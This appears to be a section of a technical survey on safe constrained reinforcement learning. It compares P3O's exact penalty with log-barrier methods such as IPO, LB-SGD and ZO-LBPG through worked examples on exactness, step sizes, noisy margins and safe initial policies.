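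Requiring κ > λ* fixes this. The first inequality in the chain is then strict for any policy with a positive violation, so every infeasible policy scores lower than π*. This agrees with Han and Mangasarian's condition. Milosevic and colleagues prove the strict version for convex problems in the appendix to their C3PO paper, although the theorem in their main text allows equality.

A user is unlikely to set κ exactly equal to an unknown threshold, so the error alone has little practical effect. Values just above the threshold are a more realistic problem. At κ = 1.01, the penalised problem has the right solution, but the policy p = 1, which always takes the risky action, scores 0.192, only 0.008 below the best feasible policy.

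For the full policy class, a user can sometimes choose a large enough κ without knowing λ* by using the upper bound λ* ≤ (J(π*) − J(π₀))/ξ, where π₀ is a policy that meets the safety limit with a positive margin ξ. In the one-state example, no policy earns more than 1, and always taking the safe action earns 0 with a margin of 0.2, so λ* ≤ 5 and any κ above 5 is enough. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022), a later paper from the P3O group about limits in individual states, also uses κ = 5, but on empirical grounds. It calls the largest multiplier intractable to estimate and reports that this value worked across tasks.

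### Local and global exactness

The last inequality in P3O's proof relies on the same convexity assumption as IPO's bound. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a policy maximises the Lagrangian because it satisfies the KKT conditions. This does not follow for a neural network, so an exact penalty can have a wrong solution elsewhere even when it has the right one locally.

The two-choice task with p = q is an example. Its reward is x², its cost is x and its limit is 1. (In the textbook form, the problem is to minimise −x² on the interval from 0 to 5 subject to x ≤ 1.) The slope of the reward at x = 1 is 2, so the multiplier is 2. With κ = 3, which is well above the multiplier, the penalised objective is

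x² − 3 × max(0, x − 1)

The penalised objective has a slope of 2 just below x = 1 and −1 just above, so x = 1 is a local maximum, with a score of 1. But the reward rises at an increasing rate and the penalty at a constant rate, so the score reaches 25 − 12 = 13 at x = 5. The global solution of the penalised problem therefore exceeds the limit by 4, even though κ satisfies P3O's condition.

Beyond the limit, the objective is lowest at x = 1.5. Gradient steps lead to x = 1 if they start below 1.5 and to x = 5 if they start above it. Whether the penalty works therefore depends on where training starts and how far each update moves the policy.

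Raising κ above 6 gives x = 1 the highest score, but x = 5 is still a local maximum, so a policy that starts close to it stays infeasible. Raising κ above 10 makes the penalty steeper than the reward everywhere, and gradient steps then reach x = 1 from any starting point. The multiplier of 2 doesn't indicate either threshold, because it describes the reward only at the limit.

For global exactness, κ must exceed the extra reward per unit of violation for every infeasible policy:

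κ > (J(π) − J(π*)) / v(π)

For the full policy class, the best reward is a concave function of the limit, so the extra reward per unit of violation is greatest for small violations. Even there it is at most the multiplier λ*, so a penalty weight above λ* is enough to preserve the original solution. For the network with p = q, however, the extra reward per unit of violation is (x² − 1)/(x − 1) = x + 1, which rises to 6 at x = 5.

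Unlike an exact penalty, a plain log barrier cannot have infeasible local optima. Here it is undefined for x above 1, so a policy at x = 5 could never be its solution.

### From exact updates to a trained policy

P3O's exactness theorem applies to a problem in which the averages are over the states that the new policy visits. Zhang and colleagues prove that the constrained update is then the same problem as the whole CMDP, so a single perfect update would finish training. Because the algorithm has data only from the current policy, it cannot solve this problem and repeatedly solves the surrogate problem instead.

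A variant of the two-choice task shows the error this causes. Suppose that the second bold action incurs the cost of 5, so the expected cost is 5pq. If the current policy has p = q = 0.4, its cost is 0.8. The surrogate predicts the cost of a new policy (p′, q′) as

5 × (p′q + pq′ − pq)

For p′ = q′ = 0.45, the surrogate predicts a cost of exactly 1, which is the limit, but the true cost is 5 × 0.45² = 1.0125. The surrogate does not account for the extra visits to the second choice that result from taking more risk at the first.

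Zhang and colleagues bound the resulting error in the penalised objective for one update by

(1 + κm) × γ × A_max × √(2δ) / (1 − γ)

where δ is the average KL divergence between the new and current policies, and A_max is the new policy's largest average advantage in any state, for the reward or any cost. They summarise this as an error of order κm√δ. At κ = 20, m = 1, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 294 times A_max, and at κ = 5 it is 84 times A_max. These figures are too large to say much about a real training run, but they explain why the paper wants both a finite κ and small updates.

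The error is less serious than the formula suggests because A_max is zero when the policy does not change. For small, smooth updates, the error therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to δ instead of √δ. In the two-choice variant, halving the change in both probabilities cuts the cost error to a quarter.

A larger κ also magnifies the error in the objective's value, but does not necessarily move its solution. If a surrogate in the one-state example always underestimated the cost by 0.03, the penalised solution would be p = 0.23 at both κ = 2 and κ = 20, although the penalty missing from the objective would be ten times larger at κ = 20.

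Clipping changes the update's solution again. In the one-state example, starting from p = 0.5, P3O's clipped cost stops falling once the risky action's probability reaches 0.4. With κ = 2, the best policy for the first update is therefore p = 0.4 instead of 0.2. If each update finds its exact maximum, p goes from 0.5 to 0.4, 0.32, 0.256 and 0.205, and reaches 0.2 on the fifth update. The final policy is correct, but the first three updates have no feasible solution under the clipped constraint, so a theorem about matching solutions does not apply to them.

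Repeated updates can correct earlier errors because each new batch measures the current policy's actual cost. The surrogate also has the correct value and slope at the current policy. If the measured gradients are accurate and training settles at a policy that no small change improves according to the surrogate, that policy also satisfies the first-order conditions for the true penalised objective. Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee a solution to the CMDP, since x = 5 also meets them in the two-choice task at κ = 3.

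## What steep gradients and noise do near the limit

Even if an objective has the right solution, gradient steps may fail to reach it. Zhang and colleagues object that a log barrier can cause numerical problems as its penalty goes to infinity, which could refer to any of three difficulties. The barrier curves sharply near the limit, which restricts the step size. Computing its gradient requires dividing by the margin, which can only be estimated during training. A single long step can also carry the policy over the limit, where the barrier is undefined. The exact penalty has finite slopes everywhere, but its gradient jumps at the limit, and noise affects it differently.

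### Curvature and the step size

In the one-state example, the barrier objective is p + (1/t) × log(0.2 − p), and its second derivative is −1/(t × margin²), where the margin is 0.2 − p. The best policy has a margin of 1/t, which makes the second derivative −t. Raising t from 20 to 1,000 therefore multiplies the curvature at the maximum by 50.

Suppose each update adds α times the slope to p, where α is the step size. Close to the maximum, the slope is about −t times the distance from the best p, so each update multiplies that distance by 1 − αt. If α is below 1/t, p approaches its best value from one side. Between 1/t and 2/t, it overshoots by less each time, and above 2/t it moves further away with every update. For p to converge, α must be below 0.1 at t = 20, 0.04 at t = 50 and 0.002 at t = 1,000. If the risky action earned 30 instead of 1, the slope would be about −900t times the distance,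 and these limits would be 900 times smaller.

The barrier is steep only in directions that change the cost, but the short steps it requires slow progress in the other directions too. Suppose a second parameter affects only the reward, with a curvature of 1. With t = 1,000 and α = 0.001, each update removes a thousandth of the remaining error in this parameter, so a tenfold reduction takes about 2,300 updates. Mathematicians call such a problem ill-conditioned because its largest curvature is many times its smallest.

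### Why the result for Newton's method does not carry over

Classical barrier programs use Newton's method, which finds each step by solving a system of linear equations built from second derivatives. If the system is ill-conditioned, small rounding errors can cause large errors in the step. Worry about this led to the decline of barrier methods in the 1970s, and *Interior Methods for Nonlinear Optimization* (Forsgren, Gill and Wright, 2002) calls it a "vague but continuing anxiety".

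The ill-conditioning is largely harmless for Newton-type methods. Margaret Wright studied the problem in *Ill-Conditioning and Computational Error in Interior Methods for Nonlinear Programming*. Stephen Wright showed in *Effects of Finite-Precision Arithmetic on Interior-Point Methods for Nonlinear Programming* (2001) that rounding errors do little harm if successive solutions stay close enough to the central path and to feasibility.

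The one-state example shows why the curvature itself is no obstacle. Newton's method divides the slope by the curvature. If the current margin is u/t, so that u = 1 is best, one Newton step changes u to 2u − u², which squares its distance from 1. Starting at u = 0.5, the next values are 0.75, 0.94 and 0.996, whatever the value of t. Newton's method also divides errors in the slope by the curvature, so near the best policy an error of 0.1 moves the step by only 0.1/t. (If u is above 2, a full step would cross the limit, so practical programs shorten it.)

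Policy-gradient training uses only first derivatives, so it doesn't correct for curvature. Adam rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, but the direction that changes the cost usually involves many parameters at once. Gradients estimated from a batch of episodes can also easily be wrong by several per cent, whereas double-precision arithmetic has a relative error of about 10⁻¹⁶.

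Even Newton-type methods need care when they solve their equations only approximately. Gould (1999), in *Iterative methods for ill-conditioned linear systems from optimization*, first transforms the equations to isolate the main cause of ill-conditioning. Rees (2016), in *The Iterative Solution of Linear Systems Arising in the Primal-Dual Interior Point*, shows that for linear programmes the error in each solution must shrink in proportion to the square root of a quantity that equals 1/t on the central path. Making t a hundred times larger therefore requires solutions ten times as accurate.

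### Noise in the margin

At t = 50, the best policy in the example is p = 0.18, with a true margin of 0.02. The training algorithm has to estimate this margin from the average cost of a batch of episodes. Each one-step episode has a cost of 1 with probability 0.18 and 0 otherwise, so the standard deviation of its cost is √(0.18 × 0.82) = 0.384, and the average over n episodes has a standard error of 0.384/√n.

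| Episodes | Standard error | Distance to the limit | Estimates beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0384 | 0.02/0.0384 = 0.52 standard errors | about 30% |
| 1,000 | 0.0121 | 0.02/0.0121 = 1.65 standard errors | about 5% |

The last column uses the normal approximation. In these batches the estimated margin is negative, so the logarithm is undefined, even though the policy is feasible. Using only the gradient formula does not help, because the implied multiplier 1/(t × margin) becomes negative and the update raises the cost.

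Positive margin estimates can also be misleading. The correct multiplier at p = 0.18 is 1, but an estimated margin of 0.01 gives 2 and an estimate of 0.001 gives 20. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* separates this error from the error in the cost gradient. The barrier multiplies an error in the cost gradient by 1/(t × margin), and an error in the margin by the steepness of the cost divided by (t × margin²). At a margin of 1/t, these factors are 1 and t times the steepness. An algorithm therefore needs cost gradients accurate to about 1/t, but margins accurate to about 1/t², to make the barrier gradient accurate to about 1/t.

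The errors do not cancel over many updates. Estimates of 0.01 and 0.03 average to the true margin of 0.02, but their multipliers, 2 and 0.67, average to 1.33 instead of 1. Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022) show in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the estimated barrier gradient can be biased even when the estimates of the cost and its gradient are not. The estimate can also be heavy-tailed, with extreme values much more common than under a normal distribution.

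A sharper barrier therefore requires more data. Keeping the best policy three standard errors from the limit takes about 3,300 episodes per batch at t = 50, 14,000 at t = 100 and 1.4 million at t = 1,000. The barrier reduces reward by 1/t in this example, so halving that loss takes roughly four times as many episodes per batch. Even with that margin, a run of 1,000 updates would produce about one estimate beyond the limit.

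Deep reinforcement learning often uses far smaller batches. The settings that Zhang and colleagues list for P3O give about 30 full-length episodes per update on both AntCircle and PointGather. If the number of bombs collected per episode in PointGather followed a Poisson distribution, a barrier method with the same batches would have to hold the average at about 0.3 to stay two standard errors below the limit of 0.5, leaving 40 per cent of the allowance unused.

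### LB-SGD's step-size rule

Usmanova and colleagues' algorithm, LB-SGD, deals with both noise and overlong steps. It follows a noisy estimate of the barrier gradient and recomputes the step size at every update so that no margin can shrink by more than half in a single update.

The rule needs a smoothness constant M, which bounds how quickly the slope of the cost can change. Let b be the current margin and θ the slope of the cost in the direction of the update. Moving a distance s in parameter space then raises the cost by at most |θ|s + Ms²/2. This is no more than b/2 if

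s ≤ b / (2|θ| + √(bM))

Earlier versions of the method divided the margin by twice the steepest slope anywhere in the feasible set. The new rule allows longer steps when the update hardly affects the cost. PPO's clipping does not depend on the margin, so at p = 0.18 it allows the risky action's probability to rise by 20 per cent to 0.216, which is over the limit.

LB-SGD also keeps the step size below the inverse of a bound on the barrier's curvature:

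M₀ + 10M/(t × b) + 8θ²/(t × b²)

where M₀ is the smoothness constant of the reward. With several constraints, the algorithm adds the last two terms for each one and uses the shortest permitted distance.

In the one-state example, M and M₀ are zero and θ is 1, so the distance can be at most half the margin, and the step size at most t × b²/8. With exact data and t = 50, a policy that starts at p = 0 moves to 0.1, 0.15, 0.159 and 0.165, and continues towards 0.18. At 0.18 the step size is 1/(8t), a sixteenth of the largest stable value, so the rule takes much smaller steps near the solution than stability requires.

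When the data are noisy, LB-SGD replaces the margin with a lower confidence bound and the slope with an upper one. The lower bound is the estimated margin minus σ√(ln(1/δ)), where σ measures the noise in the batch average and δ is the allowed chance of error. With T updates and m constraints, setting δ to 0.05/(mT) keeps every policy feasible with at least 95 per cent probability.

For 1,000 updates and one constraint, this subtracts about 3.15 standard errors. With 1,000 episodes per batch at p = 0.18, the deduction is 0.038, almost twice the true margin. The lower bound is then usually negative, so the algorithm cannot certify any step as safe. About 15,000 episodes would reduce the deduction to 0.01. Usmanova and colleagues point out that if the bound reaches zero, the algorithm stops without converging.

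To rule this out, their proof requires sufficiently accurate measurements, known bounds on the noise and smoothness, and a known starting policy with a positive margin. It also assumes that close to the limits there is always a direction that relaxes every nearly binding constraint at once. The margins then stay above c/t with high probability, where

c = ½ × (l / (4L(2m + 1)))ᵐ

Here L is the steepest possible slope and l is the minimum rate at which the shared direction relaxes the constraints. If l equals L, c is 1/24 for one constraint but about three billionths for five. This is a worst case, but it means the guarantee has little practical use when there are many constraints.

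### The price of the guarantee

Usmanova and colleagues measure accuracy by ε, which bounds both the gradient of the Lagrangian and the product of each multiplier and its margin. They set 1/t = ε. For a non-convex problem, LB-SGD needs on the order of ε⁻³ updates, and each update needs about ε⁻⁴ measurements, because the margin must be accurate to about ε² and the standard error falls only with the square root of the batch size. The total is on the order of ε⁻⁷ measurements, so halving ε takes up to 128 times as many.

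Without safety limits, every algorithm needs at least on the order of ε⁻⁴ measurements in the worst case, so halving ε multiplies that minimum by 16. Usmanova and colleagues attribute the remaining factor of ε⁻³ in their algorithm's bound to the safety requirement. But they are comparing an upper bound for their algorithm with a lower bound for an easier problem, and a better algorithm or proof might narrow the gap. The total falls to about ε⁻⁶ for convex problems and about ε⁻⁵ for strongly convex ones, whose curvature is always above some positive value. If the learner can measure only values and has to estimate gradients from them, all three totals grow with the square of the number of parameters.

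*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* applies a similar step-size rule to human judgments. It also uses the lower confidence bound on the margin in the barrier gradient, so errors tend to make the repulsion stronger. In a six-state test with three limits and ten random seeds, none of the method's policies violated a limit at either noise level. The smallest margin of any policy it ran was 0.052 with low noise and 0.048 with high noise. The primal-dual baseline's final reward was closer to the optimum, but about two thirds of its policies violated a limit.

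### LB-SGD's experiments

Usmanova and colleagues first compared LB-SGD with SafeOpt and LineBO, two methods that fit a statistical model to the objective and constraints. On a quadratic problem with four variables and eight linear constraints, LB-SGD needed fewer measurements than either. It ran in 0.8 seconds on average, compared with 41 seconds for LineBO and 213 seconds for a faster variant of SafeOpt. On a 20-variable problem with its solution at the limit, LB-SGD took 2.7 seconds and LineBO took 1,038. LineBO searches along one direction at a time, and near the limit it may have trouble finding a safe direction that improves the objective. LineBO remained efficient when the solution was well inside the limit.

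We can learn little about noisy margins from these results, because the noise in the quadratic tests had a standard deviation of only 0.001, while the limits were between 0.5 and 0.71. Reaching that precision in the one-state example would take about 150,000 episodes per update.

The reinforcement-learning test was more demanding. It used Safety Gym, where a robot has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, and a policy with about 588,400 parameters that received camera images. The agent, LAMBDA, learns a model of its environment and estimates rewards and costs from simulated runs, which reduces sampling noise but adds errors from the model. The researchers first trained the agent to reach a large goal area and then switched to a smaller one, using three robots and five random seeds.

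LB-SGD stayed within the limit after the switch, whereas costs rose quickly with an augmented Lagrangian because the agent had to learn a new multiplier. LB-SGD's final reward was slightly lower, which Usmanova and colleagues attribute to limited exploration. They acknowledge that the learned model violates their assumptions about measurement errors, so the safe transfer is evidence that the method works in practice but does not confirm the theorem. Their practical implementation also sets a small minimum for the estimated margin to prevent division by zero or a negative number.

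### Oscillation at the penalty's kink

An exact penalty has no margin in a denominator. But in the one-state example with κ = 5, the slope of the objective jumps from 1 to −4 at the limit. With a fixed step size of 0.01, each update raises p by 0.01 if it is below 0.2 and lowers it by 0.04 if it is above. Starting at p = 0.195, the policy repeats the cycle

0.205, 0.165, 0.175, 0.185, 0.195

One policy in five exceeds the limit, and the average p is 0.185.

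In general, the share of infeasible policies in such a cycle is λ*/κ, because the rises and falls must cancel. With κ = 20, only one policy in twenty is infeasible, but the fall after each violation is much larger. p drops from 0.205 to 0.015 and takes 19 updates to climb back, so it averages only 0.11. Cutting the step size to 0.001 narrows the range from 0.19 to 0.019, but no fixed step size removes the cycle. By contrast, the barrier converges with exact gradients and any fixed step size below 2/t, once the policy is close to the barrier's solution.

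The usual remedy is to reduce the step size as training continues. Adam also divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, which shortens the large downward steps. But a large penalty gradient then also shortens the steps towards higher reward that follow it.

### Noise and the penalty factor

With sampled data, the penalty is active whenever the estimated cost is above the limit, even if the true cost is below it. Let q be the probability of this. If the cost gradient is accurate and the steps are small, the average slope is 1 − κq, so the policy settles where q = 1/κ. Under the normal approximation, this gives the following values of p:

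| κ | 100 episodes per batch | 1,000 episodes per batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.236 | 0.211 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 5 | 0.168 | 0.190 |
| 20 | 0.143 | 0.180 |

With exact costs, all four values of κ have the same solution, p = 0.2. Noise smooths the kink, so κ affects where the policy settles, as it does in Gao and colleagues' smoothed penalty. If κ is too small, training settles over the limit even though κ exceeds λ* = 1. If κ is large, the policy keeps a margin below the limit and loses reward. At κ = 20 with 1,000 episodes, it settles at p = 0.18, the same as a barrier with t = 50 and exact data.

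P3O's published results do not clearly show this effect, because its average cost was below the limit on AntCircle but slightly above it on PointGather.

The exact penalty still handles a bad cost estimate better than the barrier does. The penalty's implied multiplier is either 0 or κ, however wrong the estimate is, while the barrier's can be arbitrarily large or have the wrong sign.

An active penalty also multiplies errors in the cost gradient by κ. Suppose a parameter affects only the reward, with a slope of 1, but the estimated cost gradient wrongly gives it a slope of 0.1. The combined slope, 1 − 0.1κ, is 0.5 at κ = 5 and −1 at κ = 20, so the larger penalty moves the parameter in the wrong direction. A very large κ can therefore slow learning even where it does not change the constrained optimum.

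### Tuning and schedules

The evidence suggests that κ is easier to tune than t, though none of it comes from an experiment that varied both. P3O was stable over a wide range of κ, whereas IPO's developers reported large fluctuations near the limit when t was large. Usmanova and colleagues say that LB-SGD is sensitive to noise and that the user has to choose the initial barrier weight, its rate of decrease and the number of steps per stage.

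*A Logarithmic Barrier Method For Proximal Policy Optimization* suggests that a sharp barrier can be hard to optimize even without noise in the margin. Its barrier limits changes in action probabilities, which the program can calculate exactly, but the paper warns that the best point becomes harder to find as the barrier's weight shrinks. After trying several settings on seven robotics tasks, the researchers chose a weight of 1, equivalent to t = 1.

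Raising t gradually allows long steps early in training, while the margin is wide. In tests on standard optimisation problems, LB-SGD multiplied 1/t by 0.7 every five or seven steps, or by 0.85 every three. Multiplying 1/t by 0.7 ten times makes t about 35 times larger. The step size has to shrink as t grows. In the one-state example, a fixed step size of 0.06 is stable at t = 20, where p settles at 0.15. If t then jumps to 200, the next update takes p to 0.204, which is over the limit.

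Training with a schedule still needs accurate margins at the end. In the theory for strongly convex problems, the number of measurements needed in each stage grows roughly as t⁵, so if each stage multiplies 1/t by 0.7, the last stage uses about five sixths of all the measurements. The schedule mainly reduces the number of updates that use a sharp barrier, and its final value of t still determines how much data training needs near the limit.

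Under P3O's optional schedule for κ, by contrast, the penalty may be too weak to enforce the limit early in training. If κ starts at 0.5 and grows by 1 per cent per update, it takes 70 updates to pass 1. With a step size of 0.01, a policy that began at the limit drifts from p = 0.2 to almost 0.4 in that time. Starting with a large κ avoids this drift, but the steps then have to be short from the beginning to prevent large swings around the limit.

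## Whether training must start from a safe policy

The rules that keep a barrier method within the safety limit assume that training begins inside it. An untrained network often doesn't meet this condition, which is one of Zhang and colleagues' criticisms of IPO. P3O can start from any policy. How much this advantage matters depends on whether the policies run during training must be safe.

### The barrier beyond the limit

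In the one-state example, an untrained policy takes the risky action half the time (p = 0.5). With a limit of 0.2, the margin is −0.3, so the barrier's logarithm is undefined. Defining the logarithm as minus infinity there would give every infeasible policy the same value, so training would have no gradient to follow.

The gradient formula fails too. When the policy is over the limit, the margin is negative, which makes the implied multiplier negative, so the update raises p. At t = 20 the multiplier is −0.17 at p = 0.5 and −5 at p = 0.21, so the formula pushes the policy away from the limit hardest when the policy is just over it.

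In IPO's own Point-Gather task, the untrained policy hit about 0.8 bombs per run, above the limit of 0.1. Liu and colleagues give the 0.8 figure in their test with a looser limit. They write in their 2019 text that training must first satisfy any violated constraint, but they do not explain how the Point-Gather runs did so. IPO's good results on this task are therefore not evidence that the barrier can recover from an unsafe start by itself.

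### Ways to reach a safe start

The most direct way to reach a safe policy is to begin with a phase that ignores the reward and only lowers the cost. Optimisation textbooks call this phase I, and CLARA, the successor to IPO, uses a version that lowers one cost at a time. Continuing until the cost is slightly below the limit helps, because the barrier's multiplier is very large and sensitive to errors when the margin is tiny.

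A designer can also supply a safe starting policy, either by writing a cautious controller or by training the network to imitate a careful human. In the example, always taking the safe action gives the widest possible margin, 0.2. But someone has to confirm that the network behaves this way. Fourteen harmless runs in a row show with 95 per cent confidence that p is below 0.2, because a policy at p = 0.2 would have such a streak only 4.4 per cent of the time. If the limit were 0.001, the same check would take about 3,000 runs. The check means running a policy that may be unsafe, so it carries some risk unless there is already a good reason to trust the policy.

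Another option is to loosen the limit until the initial policy is feasible and then tighten it in stages. Suppose the first limit is 0.6 and t = 20. Under the barrier, the best policy has p 0.05 below the current limit, so training raises p from 0.5 to 0.55. The next limit has to be above 0.55, or the policy would be infeasible again. Each stage must therefore lower the limit by less than 0.05, and getting down to 0.2 takes at least nine reductions. With t = 5 the margin is 0.2, and three reductions are enough, to 0.45, then 0.3, then 0.2.

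The loosened Point-Gather test shows that one stage may not be enough in practice. With a limit of 1, IPO finished at about 0.25 bombs per run, which was much better than 0.8 but would still be an unsafe start for the original limit of 0.1.

Finally, an algorithm can include a recovery step that lowers the cost whenever the policy is over the limit, as C-TRPO does. The same step handles unsafe starts and later violations. Barrier methods that work from sampled data may need such a step even after a safe start, because estimation errors can push the policy over the limit.

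### P3O's single objective

Zhang and colleagues object that recovery wastes data because it requires extra interactions with the environment. P3O needs no separate recovery phase. In the navigation task, the policy started over the hazard limit and finished within both limits while P3O's objective stayed the same.

The run shows that P3O can recover, but not that it does so with less data than a cost-only phase would need, because P3O was compared only with unconstrained PPO and with versions of itself that had one of the two limits. A calculation in the one-state example suggests that it does not always need less. Suppose a cost-only phase clips its updates as P3O does, and every update finds its exact optimum. Starting at p = 0.5, the cost-only phase moves to 0.4, 0.28 and then 0.136, which is feasible. P3O with κ = 2 moves to 0.4, 0.32, 0.256 and 0.205 before it reaches the limit, because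 a higher p still raises the reward. It therefore collects five batches from infeasible policies, while the cost-only phase collects three. With κ = 20, P3O also needs only three.

Because P3O uses a single objective, the reward still has some influence during recovery, so the agent is less likely to lose useful behaviour. A recovery phase that minimises only cost could teach a robot to stand still, and the robot would then have to learn its task from there.

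A more basic reply to P3O's claim is that safe exploration is impossible without a safe initial policy, as Ni and Kamgarpour point out. No choice of objective can change this, and a barrier method with a cost-only first phase also violates the safety requirement until that phase ends.

If training starts from a safe policy, a log barrier with a suitable step-size rule can keep all later policies feasible with high probability. An exact penalty has no effect until the predicted cost exceeds the limit, and with a fixed step size the policy can keep crossing the limit indefinitely. P3O, which uses an exact penalty, doesn't need a safe start because it doesn't guarantee that policies stay feasible during training. That guarantee is unnecessary in a simulator, where only the final policy matters.

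### What a safe start makes possible

Ni and Kamgarpour's *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* proves such a guarantee for a log barrier in a CMDP. It uses LB-SGD with a step-size rule that also accounts for the bias from cutting each run off after a fixed number of steps. Like LB-SGD's original analysis, the safety proof assumes that the learner knows a starting policy with a margin of at least ν on every constraint, and that near the limits some direction always widens all the small margins at once. It also assumes that the first and second derivatives of log π(a|s) with respect to the network's parameters are bounded. This is true of softmax policies, which turn a score for each action into probabilities, and of Gaussian policies with clipped actions.

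As in the original analysis, every margin then stays above c/t for some positive constant c. Over T updates, this holds with probability at least 1 − mTδ, where m is the number of constraints and δ is the chance of error that the user allows per constraint and update. The bound depends on the assumption about a shared direction. Ni and Kamgarpour give an example without it in which the margin can shrink to the order of e⁻ᵗ, which is about two billionths at t = 20. The number of episodes needed for an accurate barrier gradient grows as 1/margin⁴, so no realistic amount of data would be enough to estimate the gradient at that margin.

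A starting policy that is only just safe satisfies the assumption, but it can require much larger batches. The theorem requires 1/t to be no larger than the starting margin ν, so a margin of 0.01 requires t to be at least 100. The batch size in the theorem grows as t⁴, so reducing the margin from 0.1 to 0.01 can multiply the minimum batch by 10,000.

Two further assumptions lead to global convergence. One, relaxed Fisher non-degeneracy, says that the policy keeps responding to changes in its parameters. Its measure is the Fisher information matrix, the average of the gradient of log π(a|s) multiplied by its own transpose, whose smallest non-zero eigenvalue must be at least some μ > 0. The other bounds the transfer error, ε_bias, which measures how badly the policy class can represent the adjustments that the advantages call for. With these, the reward of any strictly feasible policy π satisfies

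J(π*) − J(π) ≤ m/t + (√ε_bias / (1 − γ)) × (1 + sum of implied multipliers) + (K/μ) × size of the barrier gradient

where K is a constant. The first term is the familiar barrier bias. The second is zero for a table of softmax probabilities, and the third disappears once training has converged. This result fills the gap in IPO's proof, which inferred from a zero gradient that the policy was the global optimum. The inference is approximately right if the policy class is rich enough. In the two-choice task, the network that cannot tell the two situations apart has a positive transfer error, because the best adjustment differs between the two choices.

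The most obvious safe starting policy, one that almost always takes the safe action, conflicts with the Fisher assumption. If a single parameter θ sets p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) in the one-state example, the Fisher information is p(1 − p), which is 0.16 at p = 0.2 and about 0.01 at p = 0.01, and approaches zero as p does. Such a policy has the widest safety margin, but its gradient is so small that it hardly learns. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that softmax policies violate the assumption as they become deterministic, and suggest restricting the parameters to a bounded region. A good starting policy therefore has to be safe and still try different actions.

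Ignoring logarithms, the algorithm needs on the order of ε⁻⁶ episodes to come within about ε of the best reward (ε⁻² updates with ε⁻⁴ episodes each). Halving ε therefore takes up to 64 times as much data. LB-SGD's general bound for non-convex problems was ε⁻⁷, and it guaranteed only a stationary point. The new bound's exponent of ε shows how the need for data grows with accuracy, but the bound also contains a factor of (1 − γ)⁻²² for one constraint. This factor is 10⁴⁴ at γ = 0.99, which makes the bound far too pessimistic for planning an experiment.

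For comparison, Ni and Kamgarpour cite a primal-dual method that needs ε⁻⁴ samples and keeps the average violation over training at zero. They describe their own method's extra factor of ε⁻², which is 100 at ε = 0.1, as the additional sampling needed for safe exploration. Since both figures are upper bounds, safe exploration could need fewer extra samples than this, and they leave open whether the extra samples come from the safety requirement or from their own algorithm and proof.

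In their small gridworld experiment, IPO and a primal-dual method called RPG-PD kept every policy safe, but only after manual tuning of the step size, while LB-SGD calculated its step sizes from the data. So a plain barrier method that starts from a safe policy and takes small enough steps can stay safe in practice. However, tuning the step size on a real machine may require running some unsafe policies to find out which steps are too large.

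### Safe exploration from human judgments

The feedback for training a language model usually comes from people, who choose the better of two answers or judge whether a single answer is acceptable. The algorithm then has no numerical reward or cost to measure directly. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends the log barrier to this setting with the algorithm ZO-LBPG (Zeroth-Order Log-Barrier Policy Gradient).

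The method assumes a known link between scores and judgments. Under the common Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a judge prefers answer B to answer A is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is B's score minus A's. If 73 per cent of judges prefer B, the estimated difference is about 1. When judges assess a single answer, the safety threshold replaces A's score. The constraint is a minimum harmlessness score, so the margin is the policy's score minus the threshold. ZO-LBPG averages these estimates over many answers and subtracts an allowance for error to get a lower confidence bound on the margin.

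To estimate a gradient, the algorithm shifts the model's parameters a small distance in a random direction and asks judges to compare the new answers with the old ones. "Zeroth-order" refers to this use of values instead of derivatives. Shifting the parameters creates a safety problem that ordinary policy gradients do not have, because people also read the shifted models' answers. If the current policy is just inside the limit, a shifted policy could be outside it. The paper therefore requires these auxiliary policies to be feasible too, which is stricter than Ni and Kamgarpour's definition.

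ZO-LBPG meets the stricter requirement by limiting how far it shifts the policy. Suppose every margin is at least c/t and a shift of length s can change a margin by at most Ls. If s is no more than c/(2tL), every margin of the shifted policy is still at least c/(2t).

Such small shifts make the comparison noisy, because the estimate divides a small difference in score by s. Coupled rollouts reduce this noise by using the same random numbers to generate both answers. In the one-state example, suppose the current policy has p = 0.15 and the shifted one p = 0.16, and each takes the risky action when a random number between 0 and 1 falls below its p. The two policies act differently in only 1 per cent of runs if they share the random number, but in about 26 per cent, nearly all by chance, if their numbers are independent. For a language model, coupled answers are identical until the two policies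 first pick different tokens.

The algorithm also draws a new direction for each pair of answers, whereas earlier methods used one direction for the whole batch. Estimates from those methods are right on average over many updates, but any single estimate can be far from the true gradient, so it isn't enough to certify that the next step is safe.

With a safe start and the assumptions already described, every current policy and every auxiliary policy is feasible with high probability, and training converges to an approximately optimal policy. If d is the number of trainable parameters, the method needs on the order of

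- ε⁻⁶ + d³ε⁻⁵ answers or dialogues, and
- ε⁻⁸ + d⁵ε⁻⁷ human judgments.

The paper stresses that the leading terms do not depend on d. Those terms dominate as ε goes to zero, but the other terms are larger for most practical models. Ignoring constants, ε⁻⁶ is larger than d³ε⁻⁵ only if ε is below 1/d³, which is about 0.002 for 8 parameters and 10⁻¹⁸ for a million.

### What safety cost in the experiments

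In the six-state test with three limits, the initial policy chose actions uniformly at random and happened to be feasible, with margins of 0.52, 0.40 and 0.26. It earned a reward of 3.87, compared with 5.31 for the best feasible policy. The paper compares ZO-LBPG with ZPGPD-HF, a primal-dual method that learns from the same kind of feedback.

| | ZO-LBPG, low noise | ZPGPD-HF, low noise | ZO-LBPG, high noise | ZPGPD-HF, high noise |
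|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policies over a limit | 0% | 66.6% | 0% | 68.9% |
| Worst margin of a current policy | 0.081 | −0.118 | 0.127 | −0.179 |
| Final shortfall in reward | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.18 |

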